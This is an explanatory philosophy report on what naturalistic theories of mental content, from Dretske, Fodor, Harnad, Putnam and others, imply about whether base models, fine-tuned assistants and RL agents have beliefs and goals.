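# When does a trained AI system have beliefs and goals? What naturalistic theories of mental content require

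## The question, and how the systems in question are made

A naturalistic theory of mental content is an attempt to explain, in terms that don't presuppose a mind, what makes a physical state be about something. Philosophers developed most of these theories from the 1980s on, to explain what makes a pattern of firing in a frog's brain be about flies, for example, or a pattern in a person's brain be about Saturn. They now apply the same theories to artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

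Suppose someone asks such an assistant for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. Does the assistant believe that Canberra is the capital? Arguments about this tend to treat three separate questions as one. Do the words on the screen mean anything, or do readers only take them to mean something? Is some state inside the machine about Canberra? If so, is that state a belief, or some other kind of state about the city?

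The answers matter for explanation, welfare and safety. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that people explain one another's behavior mainly by beliefs and desires, so it is worth knowing whether those also explain a chatbot's behavior or are only a metaphor. On one important view, a being's welfare depends on whether its desires are satisfied. Much of the worry about AI safety is about systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which assumes that they have goals. Claims about deception similarly assume that systems have beliefs. If the assistant had replied "Sydney", that would have been a lie only if it believed the capital was some other city. Software with no mind can still do plenty of damage, but whether a system has goals affects what one should look for inside it and what would count as fixing it.

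### Meaningful words without a mind behind them

Producing the shape of a sentence is not enough to count as using it. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has said nothing about Nero. Whether a chatbot is in the same position depends on what gives words their meaning when somebody uses them, and some respectable theories of this require very little of the user.

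On Saul Kripke's account of names, a speaker refers to a city through a chain of earlier uses that goes back to the occasion when someone named it, and the speaker may know almost nothing about the city. Language models learn from text written by people in that chain, so perhaps a model's use of "Canberra" is one more link. But Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, so his account already assumes that the speaker has mental states.

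To get around this, Grindrod draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the named thing itself and can add to the community's information about it, while consumers only use that information. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are only ever consumers, but that a consumer still uses the name in the full sense. Evans's account included an intention, which Grindrod removes. So the sentence about Canberra could be meaningful even if no internal state of the machine is about Canberra, and Grindrod doubts that models have mental content at all.

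This separation seems to have exceptions. Models also seem able to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters, and no chain of earlier uses connects those names to what they name. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this puzzle, respond by attributing intentions to the models after all. For a familiar name like "Canberra", though, the meaning of the output is poor evidence about what is going on inside the model.

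### Content, vehicle and error

The *content* of an internal state is what the state is about. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains content through truth conditions. A representation divides the ways the world could be into those that would make it true and those that would not. For states that cannot be true or false, the conditions are those under which they are accurate or satisfied. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that has the content, such as a sound wave in speech, an arrangement of neurons in a person, or a pattern of numbers in a network. The same content can have many vehicles. For example, a French sentence and an English one can both be true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia.

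People who agree on the vehicle in a language model still disagree about its content. A pattern of numbers that reliably precedes the output "Canberra" might be about the city, or it might be about the word, with a content like "this is the string that comes next". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 post that shares its title with an earlier paper of theirs, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the stranger possibility that the contents of a network's states don't match human concepts at all, because the distinctions that help a network predict text need not be the ones people draw.

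A state with content can also be wrong. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content does not fit the facts, as when someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not mistaken about anything. A theory that does not allow for misrepresentation cannot distinguish representing a thing from merely being an effect of it.

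A system whose internal states have content can produce a wrong output without misrepresenting anything. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that reads a sentence with a singular subject and produces a plural verb. An internal state may have wrongly classified the subject as plural, or it may have been right and a later step failed. To tell which, a researcher can check how the state classifies the subject, change it from plural to singular while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the model then produces the right verb. If it does, that is some evidence of misrepresentation, provided the researcher already has grounds for treating the state as a representation of number. The same two explanations are possible when an assistant answers "Sydney".

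A belief and a desire can have the same content. A man can believe that he is in Canberra, and a woman can want to be in Canberra. If he is actually in Perth, his belief is false and he ought to revise it. If she is in Perth, her desire is unsatisfied, but nothing is wrong with it. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is meant to fit the world, while a desire or goal is meant to make the world fit it. Papineau's example of a desire is thirst, which has done its job once it gets water into the body.

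Many states have content without being beliefs or goals. Papineau mentions conjectures and imaginings, which can turn out true or false even though nobody holds them as an account of how things are. An internal state about Canberra could be of that sort, or the system could be using it to play a fictional geography teacher. Showing that a state is about Canberra therefore doesn't show that it is a belief. On nearly every theory, that also depends on how the state guides what the system does.

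### Content of one's own, and content on loan

A map of Australia has content too, since it shows Canberra as the capital. But content of this kind is borrowed from an interpreter. The map has it only because people draw and read maps in a certain way.

Papineau shows that not all content can depend on interpretation, as the map's does. Someone who interprets the map gets into a mental state about Canberra, and that state must get its own content from somewhere. If it comes from a further act of interpretation, the same problem arises for that act, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have content that does not depend on other states that already have it, which philosophers call original content or original intentionality.

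A naturalistic theory of mental content has to explain how a physical system can represent something, without presupposing representation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such theories as explaining representation by physical processes, and contrast them with views on which representation is a basic feature of reality or rests on basic facts about experience. Naturalistic theories can appeal to causes and probabilities, internal structure, histories of selection, and dispositions to behave, and there is a family of theories based on each. They can use a word like "interprets" only if it can be explained without presupposing representation. Papineau, for example, counts an animal as interpreting a signal when it acts in a way that suits a certain circumstance, whether or not it has any further thought.

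The classic statement of the problem for machines is Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). It concerns symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. Harnad imagines someone learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where the definition of each unknown word contains more unknown words. This would be hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people decipher dead languages in a similar way, by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. We can interpret its symbols as being about horses or cities, but that interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as it is with a book.

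Harnad took the idea partly from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules about shapes. Searle meant it as an argument about understanding, and about computers in general. Harnad's problem is narrower, and he was hopeful about solving it. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed using them as part of the solution. A network could learn to pick out horses from their projections on a sensory surface, and that detector would connect the symbol "horse" to horses.

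A text-only language model fits awkwardly here, because it is a neural network that has, in effect, only ever had the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate Harnad's worry for such systems, which compute over vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The vectors are not arbitrary in the way symbols are, because training puts words that occur in similar contexts close together, but this closeness relates words only to other words. The paper separates five things that have been called "grounding", including ties to the senses and ties to other words, and argues that the one that matters is *referential* grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, holds that Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem but accepts that they have identified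 the right kind of grounding.

Even a full solution would leave many questions open. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system could have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. Training sets the *weights* in those sums, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Activations* are the temporary numbers that the units compute on a particular input.

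Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that a model's activations refer to things and have truth conditions, while its weights encode what it has learned. But someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it in dreamless sleep, when she isn't thinking about it. A model that is not running has no activations, so if it has any standing beliefs, the weights would have to sustain them.

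A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then revises these vectors layer by layer, mainly through *attention*, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. By the end of "The capital of Australia is", the vector for "is" can carry information from "capital" and "Australia". The model uses that last vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

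In *pretraining*, engineers feed the model existing text, often trillions of words of it, and score its predictions. The score is the *loss*. For a text made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ the usual one is

L = − Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If the next word is "Canberra", it adds about 0.1 to the loss when the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. *Gradient descent* then calculates whether a slight increase in each weight w would raise or lower the loss, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

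Nobody writes facts about Australia into the model, and this loss does not penalise falsehood as such. Where a web page gives the capital as Sydney, making "Sydney" more probable in that context lowers the loss. The objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system came to do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system made this way only predicts tokens, so that talk of representation is idle. A model might predict text about cities well by having states that keep track of cities. One has to study the trained network to find out whether it has such states.

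### The predictor, the assistant and the agent

The rest of this report uses three systems as test cases. The *predictor* is what engineers call a base model, a network that has been pretrained on text and not trained further. It continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation. Given only a question about Australia, it may continue with four more questions, as in a quiz.

Engineers make the *assistant* from the predictor by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further towards the kinds of answer they want. They first train it on sample conversations. Then people, or other models, rate alternative replies, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, the *reward* is a number derived from such ratings. If the raters care about accuracy, training now depends partly on what the capital of Australia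 really is, in a way it didn't before. But it does so only through the raters' judgments, so a wrong answer that convinces them gets the same reward as a right one.

The *agent* is a network trained by reinforcement learning to act over many steps. Its outputs are moves in a game, commands to a computer or movements of a robot arm, and it is rewarded for the result of the whole sequence. Suppose the task is to book a flight to the capital of Australia. The agent might take thirty actions, and the test is whether a valid ticket to Canberra exists at the end. Training makes the sequences that passed the test more likely, and no one has to rate the individual steps. Some agents start out as language models, while others learn from scratch.

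Engineers also use "agent" more loosely, for any language model joined to tools, memory and other software, whether or not it has had this sort of training. It is not obvious what would have the belief about Canberra in such a system. Coelho Mollo and Millière list several candidates without choosing among them: the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module, and a tool-using loop extended over time.

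## Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and what fixes the mental facts

People who argue about whether the assistant believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia often start from facts that nobody disputes. The assistant has no eyes or ears, it answers most geography questions correctly, and its weights don't change during a conversation. Each fact needs a second premise to connect it to belief, and much of the disagreement is about that premise.

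### Four definitions

Let M be a mental property, such as believing that Canberra is the capital, and let C be a condition that a system may or may not meet. C is a *necessary condition* for M if nothing could have M without meeting C:

□∀x(Mx → Cx)

The box means "necessarily" and ∀x means "for every thing x". For example, truth is a necessary condition for knowledge. Nobody can know that Canberra is in Tasmania, because that is false.

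C is a *sufficient condition* for M if nothing could meet C without having M:

□∀x(Cx → Mx)

On most accounts, knowing that Canberra is the capital is sufficient for believing it. But a naturalistic theory couldn't use that condition, because knowledge is a mental state.

A *constitutive condition* holds of everything that has M because of what M is. If N stands for "it is part of the nature of M that", the definition is:

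N[∀x(Mx → Cx)]

A constitutive condition is part of what something is, as truth is part of what knowledge is. Every constitutive condition is necessary, but some necessary conditions aren't constitutive. Every possible believer exists in a world where seven is a prime number, but that isn't part of what belief is. Laws of nature provide a less trivial example. If the laws of physics guarantee that anything that stores and revises information gives off heat, then every believer in a world with those laws gives off heat, but it would still be a mistake to include giving off heat in a theory of what belief is.

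A *supervenience base* is a class of facts that fixes the mental facts. Let B be a class of properties, and let A be the class of mental properties. A supervenes on B if any two possible things that are alike in B are also alike in A:

x ≈ y in B → x ≈ y in A, for all possible x and y

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* illustrates this with a batch of physically identical watches from an assembly line. Either they all keep good time or none of them does, because their physical makeup fixes how well they keep time. Someone could be certain of this without knowing whether the watches keep good time or which features of their makeup matter.

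A base therefore differs from a sufficient condition in two ways. The facts in a base determine whether or not a system has beliefs, whereas a system that doesn't meet a sufficient condition may still have them. It is also possible to know that a class of facts is a base without being able to state any sufficient condition in terms of those facts.

A base can also fix a fact without explaining it. Most naturalists accept that the complete physical state of the world fixes whether the assistant believes anything. But that base includes the position of every atom in every galaxy, and the definition of supervenience does not single out the facts responsible for the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of supervenience is compatible with one world that has conscious beings and another that differs by one misplaced atom and has none. Supervenience can also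 run in both directions, so fixing a fact can't be the same as explaining it. For example, the length of a square's side fixes its area, and the area fixes the length of the side.

### What a theory of content owes

Jerry Fodor, a leading figure in this project in the 1980s, asked only for sufficient conditions. In a passage from *Psychosemantics* (1987), quoted in Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, he predicted that the physicists' final catalogue of basic properties would include things like charge and spin, but not aboutness. He concluded that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. So he looked for naturalistic conditions under which one bit of the world would be about another.

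He kept to this in *A Theory of Content* (1990). His proposal there, asymmetric dependence, identifies a concept's content by comparing the causal laws that connect the concept to different things. It relies on claims about what would happen if some of those laws failed, and he didn't think he had to argue for them: "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals" (quoted in Trogdon, *Placement, Grounding, and Mental Content*).

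Fodor was trying to show that a physical state could have content at all, and one set of sufficient conditions is enough for that. Trogdon explains that the theory's apparent failure to cover the concept of a unicorn, or logical concepts like *not*, is therefore no objection to it. These would be counterexamples only if Fodor had offered a necessary condition.

A sufficient condition for content may be one that nothing can meet, in which case "Anything that meets C has content" is trivially true. Trogdon argues that Fodor's condition has this problem. Wherever there are rabbits there are undetached rabbit parts, so any law connecting rabbits to the concept *rabbit* comes with a law connecting those parts to the concept, and neither law can have the priority that Fodor's theory requires. According to Trogdon, Fodor later admitted that nothing satisfies the condition.

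Boghossian asks why a naturalist needs sufficient conditions. He doubts that anyone has shown that mental facts must supervene on physical ones, but he grants it for the sake of argument. It follows that for every belief there is some physical property that guarantees it. He finds it baffling that there could be a *necessary* connection between a configuration of molecules and the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell. A theory of content would remove the mystery by identifying a property that is clearly physical and "recognizably sufficient" for the belief. The complete state of the world may be sufficient, but nobody can look at it and see why it would be.

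A sufficient condition for meaning is also harder to find than it sounds. Suppose a rule establishes that a symbol applies to horses. The symbol might also apply to cows, in which case it doesn't mean *horse*. So Boghossian argues that a sufficient condition for meaning *horse* has to determine everything the symbol applies to and exclude everything else.

A condition may be sufficient for content even if nobody can recognise by reflection that it is. Scott Soames, responding to a related sceptical argument about meaning, denied that anyone must be able to "read off" the facts about content from the facts that determine them. Similarly, reflecting on the word "water" would not tell anyone that being H₂O is sufficient for being water, but chemists discovered that it is. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, likewise argues that a naturalist need not begin with a definition that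 can be known by reflection alone. But the naturalist should be suspicious of a theory that implies people are usually radically wrong about what they and others are thinking, just as one would be suspicious of a theory of water that implies nothing in the lakes is water.

I think this is a good reply, but it creates a problem for anyone interested in machines. It relies on testing theories of content against clear cases, which are people and some animals. Two theories could fit all of those cases equally well and still imply different things about the predictor.

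Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, argues that even a complete list of sufficient conditions would leave out something important, namely why those conditions are sufficient. He is criticizing theories that specify only the *grounds* of content, meaning the facts that make a state have the content it has. He compares someone who offers such a theory to a theorist who studies regicide through thought experiments. The theorist holds the killer's body and mind constant, varies the society around them, and discovers that whether a killing is a regicide depends on social facts. The theorist is right, but hasn't explained why it depends on them. It does so because regicide is the killing of a king, and whether someone is a king depends on his relations to other people.

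In the same way, a full description of the subatomic particles in a glass, together with the laws of physics, guarantees that the glass contains water, but other glasses of water don't fit that description. Joining all the sufficient descriptions with "or" would give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but it still wouldn't be an account of what water is.

His general argument is short. Suppose that to be F is to be G, and that something is F because it is P. Then its being P must work by making it G, since being G is all there is to being F. So a full explanation of why P makes things F has to mention what F is. For content, Greenberg is thinking of the fact that people can have a concept in two very different ways, either by mastering it themselves or by deferring to others who have. A theory that lists both ways without saying what they have in common could be describing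 any of three situations:

- There is no common nature. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and that is all there is to say.
- There is one nature with several grounds. Two surfaces can reflect light in quite different ways and be the same shade of blue, perhaps because being blue is a matter of the response they produce in people.
- There is one nature, but nobody can fully spell it out. This may be true of obligation, which can come from swearing an oath or from knowingly accepting the benefits of a shared practice.

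Paul Horwich would reject the demand. He holds that each word has its meaning because of a basic fact about its use, the one that explains all its other uses, and that meaning in general has no nature to discover. Greenberg replies that this leaves a pattern unexplained, since every word gets its meaning in the same sort of way. Fodor could object that he never promised an account of the nature of content. But Greenberg thinks an account can explain the pattern without being reductive. He isn't asking for a complete account in more basic terms, and he isn't optimistic that anyone will find one. He suggests that to have a concept is to be answerable to the standards that belong to it. Deferring to others makes a person answerable to the community's standards, while someone who doesn't defer takes her own competence as the standard.

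For humans, a list of grounds for mental content that covers every known thinker is probably enough for most purposes. But such a list can't tell us whether to add a new case, such as a trained network. If brains have content in one way and networks have something similar in another, we would want to know whether the two share a property, as two blue surfaces do, or only a name, as two different minerals can. Only an account of what content is, even a partial one, could settle that.

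### What it takes to deny belief, and to attribute it

The definitions give four possible results when someone checks a system against a condition C:

| | The system meets C | The system fails C |
|---|---|---|
| C is necessary for belief | Open | It has no beliefs |
| C is sufficient for belief | It has beliefs | Open |

Anyone who denies that the assistant has beliefs needs a necessary condition for belief that it fails, and anyone who attributes beliefs to it needs a sufficient condition that it meets. "It was only trained to predict text" is an argument for denial if being trained for something else is necessary for belief, but not on its own.

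Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument that has the right form for denying that language models have beliefs, because it relies on a necessary condition. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a person has a belief only if she ought to change it in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that she ought to do something only if she can. Being able to revise a belief is therefore necessary for having it. A sceptic then adds that a language model's weights are frozen after training, so it can't revise its beliefs and doesn't really have any. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model can still revise its views within a conversation, using what the user tells it, though what it stores in its weights doesn't change. Their answer accepts Helton's condition and disputes whether models fail it. Someone could also dispute the condition, since people seem to have some beliefs that no evidence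 would change.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Goldstein and Levinstein report their view, argue instead that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument treats those abilities as sufficient for having beliefs and desires. An objector has to describe something that could have the same abilities without believing anything. Pointing out that models lack bodies would not answer the argument.

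The two "open" results settle nothing, but they can still be evidence. If C is necessary for M, then everything with M meets C, and probability theory gives:

P(M | C) = P(M) / P(C)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has beliefs and a 50% chance that it meets C. If she learns that it does meet C, she should raise her estimate that it has beliefs to 40%. Meeting C is weaker evidence the more she expected it, so if she had been 95% sure that the system would meet C, she should raise her estimate only to about 21%.

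Showing that a system lacks a particular belief is harder than showing that it has no beliefs at all. Boghossian shows this in arguing against a family of causal theories that includes Fodor's. Defenders of these theories try to describe, in physical terms, a situation in which only magpies could cause the thought "there's a magpie". But a person might see a currawong, another Australian bird, believe that Australia has no currawongs, and conclude that it's a magpie. The theorist must therefore rule out that background belief, along with every other belief that could lead someone from a non-magpie to a magpie thought. Checking that a physical description rules out a belief requires a necessary condition for having that belief, and these theories offer only sufficient ones. Even with both kinds of condition, the theorist would have endlessly many beliefs to rule out.

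Someone who denies that the predictor has any beliefs can avoid the endless list, because failing one necessary condition for belief in general would rule them all out. The list is a problem for more specific claims. Suppose the assistant answers "Sydney" and a researcher wants to show that it doesn't believe this and is only playing a confused student. She is assuming that the assistant has some beliefs, so she can't argue that it fails a general condition for having them. She needs to know what it would take to have this particular belief.

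A healthy adult human brain, in a body and with an ordinary upbringing, is sufficient for belief, but this doesn't show that it is necessary. So people can't infer from it, as they sometimes try to, that the assistant lacks beliefs because it has no neurons or body. Supervenience doesn't support that inference either. If human beliefs supervene on brain states, then two people with the same brain states have the same beliefs, but nothing follows about a system with no brain.

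Philosophers also have a positive reason to expect more than one base. They call a property *multiply realisable* if physically very different things can have it, as different kinds of gas can have the same temperature. Many think mental properties are like this, which is one of the main reasons they became interested in supervenience, since it doesn't require each mental property to be identical to one physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that causal theories assume a purely physical system could have content of its own. A genuinely thinking robot would need internal parts that have such content in virtue of purely physical conditions. This allows for machine belief but doesn't show that any existing machine has beliefs.

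Humans have beliefs, so the full set of human features is sufficient for belief, but we don't know which of those features are unnecessary. A network might share some of them, such as internal states that carry information and guide output, and lack others, such as pain and hunger. If the shared features are sufficient on their own, the network has beliefs. Knowing that the full set is sufficient doesn't settle whether the shared features are, so the human case alone doesn't support attributing beliefs to the network.

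### Five conditions from rival theories

With no agreed theory of content, Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing one. They take five conditions on mental representation from competing theories and argue that language models satisfy all of them:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states are causally responsible for what the system does.
- They lead to outputs in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
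- Relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent.
- They arose from a process of selection, which for a language model is training.

If five theorists each hold that their own condition is sufficient for content, and one of them is right, then a model that meets all five conditions has content. This would be a very good argument, because we wouldn't have to know which theorist is right.

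The evidence doesn't quite support that argument, because the theories mostly treat these conditions as necessary, not sufficient. Goldstein and Levinstein introduce the informational condition with a claim they attribute to Fred Dretske and others, that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. They also state the structural condition in "only if" terms, and add that it may not be sufficient, since several different networks of properties can have the same structure. They call selection a "potential necessary condition". Fodor required anything that counts as a representation to have causal power and to figure in ordinary patterns of reasoning. If all five conditions are necessary, then meeting them shows that none of them rules out representations in language models, but not that language models have representations.

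The five conditions might be sufficient together, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest when they say that structural conditions can combine with others to give a full theory. But then a single state would have to meet all five, and the evidence comes from many systems. Much of the evidence about information and causal power comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their evidence about structure comes largely from how GPT-3 and other text-only models handle colours and directions. The case for selection is a general argument about gradient descent. Othello-GPT's states for the squares of the board probably come closest to meeting all five conditions.

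Even that wouldn't settle what the state is about, since two theories can both imply that it has content but differ on whether it is about a city or only a word.

Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, thinks that the project of naturalising content stalled in the mid-1990s because none of the main theories was remotely plausible for all mental states. Causal and selection-based theories look promising for perception but hopeless for a concept like *democracy*. Theories based on inference, or on the best interpretation of behavior, do better with *democracy* but leave too many assignments of content equally good. More recent theories give one account of perception or other simple representations, then build a second account on it for complex concepts. If a theory of that kind is right, checking the conditions one by one could mislead, because a text-only model might reason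 about democracy in all the right ways but lack the simpler representations on which that reasoning has to be built.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little, though they think language models satisfy them much more fully. They also hold that belief and desire require both representation and stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence about those dispositions inconclusive.

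So their strategy works better as a defence than as a proof. A sceptic who says that language models can't represent anything because they carry no information about the world, or because nothing selected their internal states, has to answer the evidence on that condition. To keep denying content after that, the sceptic needs another necessary condition and a reason to think that models fail it. Meeting the five conditions is also positive evidence for content, as the formula above describes. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising it was that a text predictor would meet them, and for some of the five it was fairly surprising.

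### Twin weight files

Only some of these conditions can be checked by looking inside the system. A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, adapted to neural networks, illustrates the difference.

Suppose there is a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes the same, and people there call it "water". Engineers on each planet train a predictor on their own planet's texts, using nothing written after 1700, when nobody on either planet knew what the liquid was made of. The two collections of text match letter for letter. The engineers use the same code and the same random numbers, so every step of gradient descent is the same too, and they end up with two weight files that are identical to the last digit. (Putnam used people, and critics pointed out that people are largely made of water, so his twins couldn't be exact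 duplicates. Weight files don't have this problem.)

Boghossian takes from Putnam and Saul Kripke the view that a word like "water" works as if someone had introduced it to name whatever kind of stuff most of the local samples belong to. On this view, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, even though nobody in 1700 could have told the two apart. Do the internal states that the two predictors use to handle the word also differ in what they refer to?

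If content supervenes *locally*, on what is inside the system, they can't differ. The inside here means the weights, the activations and the code, and the twins share all of these. If content supervenes only *widely*, on the inside together with the system's surroundings and history, the twins can have different contents. Write I for the internal facts and E for the facts about surroundings and history:

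Local: same I → same content

Wide: same I and same E → same content

Local supervenience implies wide supervenience, but not the reverse.

Suppose that the engineers turn both predictors into assistants. A ship delivers a tank of XYZ to Earth, and someone describes the liquid to both assistants and asks what it is. Both reply "water". If their states differ in reference, the assistant trained on Earth is wrong and its twin is right, though every number in the two computations is the same. A researcher could not find out which one is misrepresenting the liquid by probing their activations, and would need to know where the training text came from.

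Defenders of local content can resist this conclusion by saying that the two assistants' *words* differ in reference, because the words belong to different communities, while their internal states share a content such as "the clear liquid in the lakes". This is consistent with the possibility that an output can be meaningful in a way that no internal state is. Alternatively, they can recognise two kinds of content. Chalmers mentions that Ned Block, Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman each separate a state's role in reasoning from its truth conditions. The two assistants' states would have different truth conditions but the same role in reasoning, which would explain why the assistants always produce the same text.

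Among the main theories, those that appeal only to internal structure, or only to inferences between internal states, have to treat the twins alike. Theories that appeal to causes outside the system, or to what training selected a state to track, can treat them differently.

They still need to specify which outside facts count, and what the system can distinguish is not enough. Boghossian imagines a third substance, ABC, that differs from H₂O only in ways that would show up inside a black hole, where nobody could survive to measure them. In any situation people can get into, ABC can cause them to say whatever H₂O can. If a word meant whatever *could* cause its use, "water" would therefore mean "H₂O or ABC". Fodor tried to exclude ABC by requiring that a substance has actually caused some uses of the word. Boghossian replies by supposing that the lakes contain traces of ABC, which sometimes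 do cause people to say "water". ABC would still be an impurity in the water, as iron pyrites is in a sample of gold, and the word would still mean H₂O.

"Surroundings and history" also covers several things. If someone sends Earth's weight file to the other planet, and people there use it for twenty years to ask about their lakes, the model's training connects its word "water" to H₂O, but its current use connects the word to XYZ. A theory with a wide base has to specify which of these connections matters and when, if ever, the content changes.

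Goals raise the same issue. Suppose each planet builds an agent from its own file and trains it to fill a tank with water, and that the agents do have this goal. The two agents have the same weights and send the same commands to identical pumps. If the contents of their goals depend on their surroundings, a tank full of XYZ satisfies one agent's goal but not the other's.

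## Carrying information about the world

The number of rings in a tree stump is a good guide to the tree's age, whether or not anyone ever counts them. Informational theories of content start from connections like this. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of the connection. As Goldstein and Levinstein state it, a state S carries the information that p if and only if

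P(p | S) = 1

given certain background conditions. For tree rings, these would include weather that lets the tree add one ring a year.

Later theorists have asked for less. On one weaker version, S only has to make p more likely than it was before, so that P(p | S) > P(p). Another version uses *mutual information*:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Z is whatever we want to know, such as whether a text is about dogs, and H is uncertainty measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). Mutual information is how much learning the system's state reduces uncertainty about Z, on average.

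Suppose a researcher runs the predictor on 1,000 texts and records when one internal state is active:

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| About wolves | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| About neither | 0 | 855 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

When the state is active, the probability that the text is about dogs rises from 0.10 to 90/135, or about 0.67. Knowing whether the state is active reduces uncertainty about whether the text is about dogs from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.20, so the mutual information is about 0.27 bits. The state carries information about dogs by both weaker standards, but not by Dretske's, which requires a probability of 1. Of the obvious candidates for what the active state indicates, only "dog or wolf" meets that requirement.

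### The disjunction problem

A state that guarantees p never occurs when p is false, so if a state's content is the information it strictly carries, it cannot misrepresent. When a wolf text activates the state, its content is *dog or wolf*, which is true of the wolf text, so we cannot say, as we would like to, that the state means *dog* and the activation is an error. We can treat any apparent mistake in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

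The weaker versions allow for error, since a third of the texts that activate the state aren't about dogs. But they give the state too many contents. Activation raises the probability that a text is about dogs 6.7-fold and the probability that it is about wolves 7.4-fold, so the state carries information about both. Choosing the content with the most mutual information doesn't pick out "dog", because "dog or wolf" has about 0.52 bits, nearly double the figure for "dog".

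*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields talk about representation, gives a perceptual example. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though her internal states carry just as much information about its location as anyone else's.

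Dretske's own solution was to count only the information a state carries during a learning period, so that later activations by other things would be errors. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. This is less of a problem for a network, whose weights stop changing at a definite step, although fine-tuning may start them changing again. Fodor's other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that other things would also have activated the state during learning. Even if the training texts never mentioned wolves, a wolf text shown just before the last step would have activated it, so it is unclear why we should say that the network learned *dog* rather than *dog or wolf*. Replying that the engineers had dogs in mind wouldn't help, because a naturalistic theory can't explain content by somebody's intentions.

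Under Robert Rupert's "best test" theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The restriction to natural kinds is meant to exclude contents like "dog or fox on a dark night". In the table, wolves activate the state 45 times out of 45 and dogs only 90 times out of 100, so by this rule the state means *wolf*. This answer is definite, but it would change to *dog* if the table included fifteen more wolf texts that failed to activate the state.

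### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution was to compare the causal connections themselves, instead of how often each one operates. On his theory, the state means *dog* if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- If anything else causes it, that connection depends on the dog connection, and the dog connection doesn't depend on it in return.
- The dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

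Suppose wolves activate the state only because they look like dogs to the system. If dogs stopped activating it, wolves would stop too. But if the system got better at recognising wolves and they stopped activating it, dogs still would. The wolf connection depends on the dog connection and not the other way round, so wolves count as errors. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but that doesn't mean their salivation is a thought about food.

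One objection is that a surgeon with a microelectrode could produce almost any brain state directly, and the causal connection between the stimulation and the state doesn't depend on dogs. This is even easier in a network, where anyone with access to the activations can set them by hand. If such causes count, almost no state meets the second condition.

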